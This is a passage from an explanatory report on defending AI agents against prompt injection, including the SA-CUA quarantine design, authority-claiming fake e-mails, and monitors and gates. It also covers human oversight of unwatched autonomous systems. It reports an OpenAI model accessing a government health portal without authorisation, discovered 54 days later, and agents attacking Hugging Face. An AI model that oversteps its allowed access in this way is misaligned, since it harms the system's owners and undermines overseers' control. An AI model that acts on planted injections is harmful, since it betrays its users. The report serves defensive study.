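sources of new file ⊇ sources of file 1 ∪ sources of file 2 ∪ ...

The symbol ⊇ means that the new record contains at least everything on the right. In the invoice example, the agent may read the invoices and write to the auditor, but may not send the auditor a file containing raw invoice rows. Before each consequential action, the monitor compares the records with the user's limits and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. A gate then blocks forbidden and unknown actions without asking anyone.

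In tests with two small language models, the gate cut harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. But the monitor depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, it detected 64% of harmful combinations instead of 86%, and the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks because the gate blocked so many unknown cases. The monitor also needs an exact list of the agent's actions, which is easier to get from structured tools than from clicks on a screen.

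### How SA-CUA works

SA-CUA, which Seip, Markovinović and Hein presented in October 2026, lets the planner see the trusted parts of the screen. It works in six steps.

1. The user describes the task. A program checks whether the description is specific enough and returns it if not. "Follow the instructions on screen" fails, because strangers could have written those instructions.
2. A language model proposes rules for which parts of each type of page are trusted. It works from the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen that screen readers use, with the text removed so that nothing written on the page can influence the rules. A later check against the original text can remove trust but never add it.
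3. While the agent works, software hides the page content by default and reveals only what the rules allow, along with the program's own menus and toolbars. Forum posts, e-mails and reviews stay hidden from the planner.
4. If the planner needs a value from a hidden area, it asks the quarantined model for a specific type of value. The answer comes back as a sealed variable, which the planner can pass on to the user but cannot read.
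5. To read the value or use it in a consequential action, the planner has to get it endorsed. One component works out what the value should be from trusted sources, without seeing the value itself. A fixed comparison then accepts or rejects it.
6. Software blocks clicks and typing in untrusted areas. Scrolling is always allowed.

Suppose a user asks the agent to install a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner can't read the post, but if its own knowledge also suggests termcolor, the two names match and the planner may use it. If an attacker has replaced the name in the post, the names don't match and the agent doesn't install the package. The attacker can stop the agent from completing the task but can't choose what it installs.

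This check does not rely on a language model to judge whether a value looks right, so an attacker cannot use persuasive text to get a value accepted. It works on the same principle as emergency braking with an independent sensor.

The researchers compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an ordinary, unprotected agent. The figures below were measured with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

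| Measure | Ordinary agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in content the task needed: attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions planted in content the task needed: user's tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| False value in place of the right one: attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| False value in place of the right one: user's tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
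| General computer tasks without an attack: tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks without an attack: tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA completed far more tasks than CaMeL-CUA in every test, but when nobody was attacking, it completed only a little over half as many as the ordinary agent. This is partly because it hides too much. On 160 screens that the researchers labelled by hand, the rules hid all untrusted free text but also 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, successful runs also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), or 4.2 times as many after allowing for stored text.

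The protection depends on the user listing trusted websites and contacts beforehand, and on attackers not having taken over any of them. Because some tasks would be impossible otherwise, the design also accepts GitHub as a source of evidence for some values, even though strangers can publish there. The design protects the agent from outside manipulation but does not guarantee privacy, so the agent could still reveal confidential information in a public post. The researchers designed the attacks in these tests themselves, and attackers have often found ways around earlier defences after studying them.

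Seip and colleagues move most of the user's work to the start. Writing a list of trusted contacts once, without time pressure, is easier than judging hundreds of prompts. But a mistake in that list affects every later task, and no prompt gives the user another chance to catch it.

### Whether agents will always fall for injections

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data cannot solve prompt injection. Its example is an e-mail that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The e-mail contains no suspicious command, but the agent has to determine whether the statement is true and may have no evidence either way.

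An attacker can always invent a claim that would justify the action if it were true, so an agent will either accept some lies or reject some genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present this as an informal argument, not a proof.

They also tested two current detectors on 4,200 pairs of e-mails, identical except that one message in each pair falsely claimed authority. The detectors achieved AUC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. In another test, attacks that targeted an e-mail assistant's understanding of the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

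Training a model to resist injections did not help with these e-mails. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the messages that claimed authority, while a version trained to resist injections did so for 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to ignore suspicious wording without teaching it what the user had permitted.

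The SA-CUA results are compatible with this argument. SA-CUA stopped every attack in the tests partly by refusing to act on information it could not verify, and it completed fewer ordinary tasks as a result. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that an agent asked to buy a laptop with certain features often has only the seller's word that the laptop has them. When a trusted source exists, however, the agent can check claims against it instead of accepting or rejecting them all.

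For the remaining cases, the agent can defer to a person who has another source of evidence. For example, a manager could phone the head of department about the refund. The manager would know what to ask if the prompt showed which claim was unverified.

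## Systems that act with no one watching

A manager can phone the head of department about a doubtful refund only if the agent stops to ask and the manager is there to answer. Many systems run without such a check. A fully autonomous agent, such as a program that pays invoices overnight or a driverless taxi, chooses and carries out actions while no person approves or watches them.

### The argument from unobserved action

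The case against relying on override for such systems has two premises:

1. An override prevents a harm only if someone notices the error before the harm becomes irreversible.
2. Nobody observes a fully autonomous agent during that time.

If both are true, an override cannot prevent the first harm, only stop the agent from repeating the error after someone discovers it.

The chance of rescue is the product of the probabilities of five conditions. If no one is paying attention, that chance is zero, even if the stop button works perfectly and the person who would press it has excellent judgement.

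The premise about noticing in time is hard to deny. How long it takes to notice an unwatched agent's error depends on what eventually reveals it, such as a customer's complaint or a monthly audit. But the premise describes harm as a single event, and many harms build up over time. Suppose a hijacked agent starts copying 10,000 customer records at 100 a minute, and someone responds to an alert and stops it after 20 minutes. The attacker gets 2,000 records instead of 10,000, so the override has prevented most of the first harm.

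The point at which a harm becomes irreversible also varies, and designers can sometimes postpone it. The following examples are hypothetical.

| Error by an unwatched system | When the harm becomes irreversible | What someone who checks once a day can do |
|---|---|---|
| A car misses a stop sign and hits a cyclist | Within seconds | Take other cars off the road |
| An agent sends a private key to a stranger | When the stranger uses the key | Replace the key, perhaps in time |
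| An agent deletes a folder that has a 30-day backup | After 30 days | Restore the folder |
| A program wrongly refuses loans | At a different time for each applicant | Reconsider recent refusals and correct the program |

A person can monitor a whole fleet even when no one is watching each machine. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and a sticker on a lamp post makes every robot that passes turn into the road. After three robots have done this at the same corner, a monitoring program alerts an engineer, who closes the corner to the others. This protects all later robots, but the alert comes too late for the first three.

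Fleet monitoring also needs a pattern to detect, and an attacker who chooses a single target may not leave one. The argument is therefore strongest for a fast, permanent harm that sets off no alarm, and much weaker for a slow leak or a reversible deletion.

### How many reviewers 50 agents need

A company could try to solve the problem by having people review every consequential action. Suppose it runs 50 software agents, each of which takes one such action per minute, and a reviewer needs 10 seconds to check it. The reviewing work that arrives each minute is

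50 × 10 seconds = 500 seconds

One person can do at most 60 seconds of reviewing in a minute, so the company needs 500 ÷ 60 = 8.3 people reviewing without a pause, which means at least nine on duty.

Covering nights and weekends takes many more reviewers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts at a driverless trucking company, where remote staff alternate between three and four working days a week. Each person works an average of 42 of the week's 168 hours, or a quarter, so keeping nine reviewers on duty at all times would require 36 employees, before allowing for breaks, holidays and illness.

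Ten seconds may also be too short. Hossain's volunteers took about 33 seconds per decision with the most effective prompt. At that pace, the company would need 28 reviewers on duty.

One reviewer working at 10 seconds per action could check six of the 50 actions each minute, or 12%. If the reviewer chose actions at random, a single harmful action would have an 88% chance of escaping review. If the agents repeated it, the chance that the reviewer would see at least one instance would rise to 72% after ten harmful actions and 90% after 18. Spot checks can therefore limit repetition but are a poor way to prevent the first harm.

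Human review becomes practical if only a few actions have to wait for it. Fifty agents working around the clock take 72,000 consequential actions a day. Suppose one in 1,000 is irreversible, and software holds those actions for up to a day. A reviewer then has 72 actions a day to check, which takes about 40 minutes at 33 seconds each. But the software has to identify which actions are irreversible, and an attacker will look for an irreversible action that it classifies as reversible.

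### What remote staff can do for a driverless taxi

Companies that run driverless taxis employ staff to assist the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If its cars average 20 mph while moving, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 for each staff member on duty.

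Waymo's staff answer questions that the cars send, and each car's software can use or reject the advice. They are not asked to watch 17 roads at once, which nobody could do. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that a car sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, and that it usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies. Waymo also said that remote assistance is not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

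Remote advice can arrive too late in an emergency, mainly because the person giving it needs time to look at the scene and decide. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a message and its reply typically spend about half a second or less in transit. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, a car travelling at 35 mph covers 78 metres before the advice arrives.

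Other companies set similar limits, as their replies to the senator in February and March 2026 show.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path around an obstacle | Cannot drive the car, though a tool can prompt a stopped one to leave a fast road at 2 mph |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck asks | Cannot drive the truck |
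| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Have no access to steering, braking or speed |
| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | Can take control only at 2 mph or less, and then drive at up to 10 mph |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training when it wrote to the senator. Tesla, which has run a taxi service in Austin since June 2025, describes remote driving as a way to move a car stuck in a bad position.

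These limits have a security benefit. Interiano points out that nobody, inside or outside Aurora, can drive its trucks remotely, so an attacker who stole a staff member's login could not steer one into traffic. But the limits also mean that staff can do little about an error in progress. Someone in the office who saw a Waymo car heading for a junction too fast could not brake it.

The office may not hear about an error caused by an adversarial input. A car that fails to detect a stop sign, for example, does not request help with it. According to Tesla's letter, staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request. To control the car directly, they also need permission from its driving system, which an attack may have misled.

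A passenger can do some of the watching. Riders in Tesla's taxis can ask for help and talk to remote staff, so someone who notices that the car has driven through a stop sign can report it. The report would come too late for that junction but might prevent the same error at the next one. When a taxi is driving empty to a customer, no one is aboard to make that report.

Designers can plan for a request for help that goes unanswered. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no one replies, for example by pulling off the motorway. This protects against a broken connection, which the truck can detect, but not against cases where the truck misreads the road and so sends no request.

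Outsiders cannot tell how much these services depend on human help. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a report on remote assistance on 31 March, and complained in a letter to the US road safety regulator that the companies it had questioned refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests reveals little, since cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point about requests, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish how often human advice changed a car's plan.

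Waymo also reports that its cars, over their first 127 million miles without a driver, had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. If the company's figure is right, a car can be safe in ordinary traffic with nobody watching it. The figure does not show how the cars would perform under attack, because deliberate attacks on their cameras were probably very rare in those miles.

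### Military sensing and weapons out of contact

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that adversarial inputs are especially likely in war because they take effort to build, and an enemy has the time to make them and controls the places where AI systems operate. His first recommendation is to keep people in or on the loop, since the same inputs rarely fool people, and people can guide the system back to sensible behaviour.

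Danks then points out that this advice fails for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems. These collect far more data than people can examine, so software has to select what people see. If an attack misleads that software, a commander with full control over every weapon may still base decisions on a false picture of the situation. Danks considers this corruption of human awareness a greater concern than direct attacks on a system's decision-making.

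Suppose drones send back 100,000 images a day, and software selects the 200 most suspicious-looking ones for an analyst. If a pattern on a roof makes a bus look like a missile launcher to the software, the image joins the 200, and the analyst can see the bus and correct the error. If a pattern makes a launcher look like a bus, the analyst has no chance to correct the error because the image stays among the 99,800 that no one opens.

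A false alarm is easier to catch than a missed threat, partly because it makes people look for confirmation. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer error in 1980 that showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. No attacker caused the error, but it shows the value of having an independent system to check against. If the computers had failed to show a real attack, nothing would have prompted anyone to compare the systems.

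One possible remedy is to require the software to supply evidence for its conclusions, but Danks sees several difficulties. Using only systems that can explain their conclusions may reduce performance. Some sensors analyse data on the spot and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when a person wants to check it. In a crisis, there may also be no time to check the evidence.

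Analysts could still inspect a random sample of the rejected images if the sensors stored them. Checking 1,000 of the 99,800 would give them about a 1% chance of seeing any particular hidden launcher. They would have a better chance of discovering a trick that the enemy used hundreds of times, so sampling, again, would do more to limit a trick's repeated use than to prevent its first success.

When a weapon loses contact, its operator may be paying full attention but have no way to send a command. An enemy who can jam the radio and place an adversarial patch near the target can remove the override and mislead the weapon in the same attack. The American rule on breaking off attacks does not help if the misled weapon detects no problem.

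Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses the signal. If it continues, it acts on increasingly old information. If the operator last confirmed ten minutes ago that an area was free of civilian vehicles, a bus travelling at 60 km/h could since have arrived from 10 km away. If the weapon had to break off after one minute without contact, the bus could have come from no more than 1 km away. The shorter limit protects civilians better but lets the enemy defeat the weapon by jamming it. Which risk matters more depends on the target and on who else is nearby, and someone has to make that judgement before the launch.

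### Discovery after 54 days

Software agents can also finish their work long before anyone learns what they have done. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model had struggled to answer a research question about spending on medicines and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. No adversarial input was involved, so the case is relevant here only because of the delay before anyone learned what the model had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released to the Australian parliament.

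| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |

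The access happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, which was late morning on 18 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* uses the earlier date. It was an ordinary working day for OpenAI, so the delay was not due to staff being asleep, but no one was observing this run.

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company began the review after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in a separate incident in July. Without the July incident, OpenAI might have discovered the Australian one even later. The Australian side had also missed the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime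 minister as saying that an investigation would examine why.

By 12 August, an override could stop similar runs but could not affect this one. There was further delay because OpenAI sent its notification to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

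The extent of the harm took time to establish, even after the discovery. The e-mail of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The later account in IT-Online lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the e-mail could have left the credentials unchanged.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If that is right, staff would have noticed in perhaps minutes instead of weeks, and might have interrupted the agent partway through. But the monitoring would have to flag the activity as unusual, which is harder when an attacker has designed the agent's actions to look routine.

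### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues draw the most restrictive conclusion, that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They divide agents into five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which existing functions to run, and when. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the model can write and run new code beyond limits people have set.

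They compare the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that risks to people grow as people give up control, and they see no clear benefit in the last step. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches its developers did not foresee. It could also combine individually safe actions into something harmful.

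A critic can object that this definition does not separate watched systems from unwatched ones, so banning the fifth level would leave many unwatched systems in use. A driverless taxi does not write new code as it drives, yet nobody watches it. An invoice agent with a few fixed functions could empty a bank account overnight. But a programming agent may be fairly safe if it writes code in a closed-off test environment and an engineer checks the result.

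Mitchell and colleagues can reasonably reply that they do not treat the lower levels as safe. They also call for reliable override systems, clear boundaries and ways to verify that agents stay within them. Code matters because an agent that can write any program may find a way around those boundaries. But they base their case on earlier research and product claims, and do not measure how often agents cause harm. "Some level of human control" also has little value if one person has to watch 50 agents.

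Others would rely on fast automatic safeguards instead of human reviewers. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. At the rate assumed above, 5,000 agents would need 833 reviewers on duty. Automatic systems can also act faster than any person, which is one reason to prefer safeguards such as emergency braking with an independent sensor.

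A fast safeguard can also make mistakes quickly. If a computer had been authorised to respond on its own to the false missile warning of 1980, its speed would have been disastrous. The human check was useful partly because it was slow. An automatic safeguard also covers only the dangers its designers anticipated. Emergency brakes, for example, are not designed to stop an attack on the steering.

Supporters can answer that automatic systems should have the power to stop things but not to start them. Pausing a payment by mistake delays it by a few hours, but a mistaken missile launch cannot be undone. Danks mentions a precedent in financial markets, which adopted rules to contain runaway interactions between trading programs after a series of sudden crashes. This answer works only where stopping is safe, so it fails for a car in a fast lane or a drone in the air.

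A third group would accept that no one is watching and limit in advance what the agent can do, so that the limits apply even if no one recognises the attack. The agent might be allowed to read most files but send only a few, move files to a recycle bin but not erase them, and spend up to a fixed amount before it stops automatically. The speed caps on remote driving work the same way, as do CaMeL and SA-CUA, which restrict what an agent may do with untrusted content.

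Limits can still allow serious harm. An agent with permission to send one file can send the wrong one, and a spending limit would not stop it from disclosing a trade secret. Tight limits also make agents less useful, as SA-CUA's lower completion rate on ordinary tasks showed. Advocates reply that limits reduce damage even when they fail to prevent it. For example, halving a delivery robot's top speed cuts the energy of a collision at top speed by three-quarters, whatever caused the robot to swerve.

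The details of a limit determine how well it copes with late discovery. Suppose an attack makes 50 agents waste money, and each may spend $100 a day. The largest possible loss is

50 agents × $100 × days until discovery

If discovery takes 54 days, as it did in the Medicare case, the loss could reach $270,000. If the agents instead share a total budget of $5,000 and need a person's approval to spend more, the loss cannot exceed $5,000 before someone has a reason to look. That person still has to compare the spending with something the agents did not write, such as delivery records or a supplier's own invoices, because a misled agent's report may show nothing wrong.
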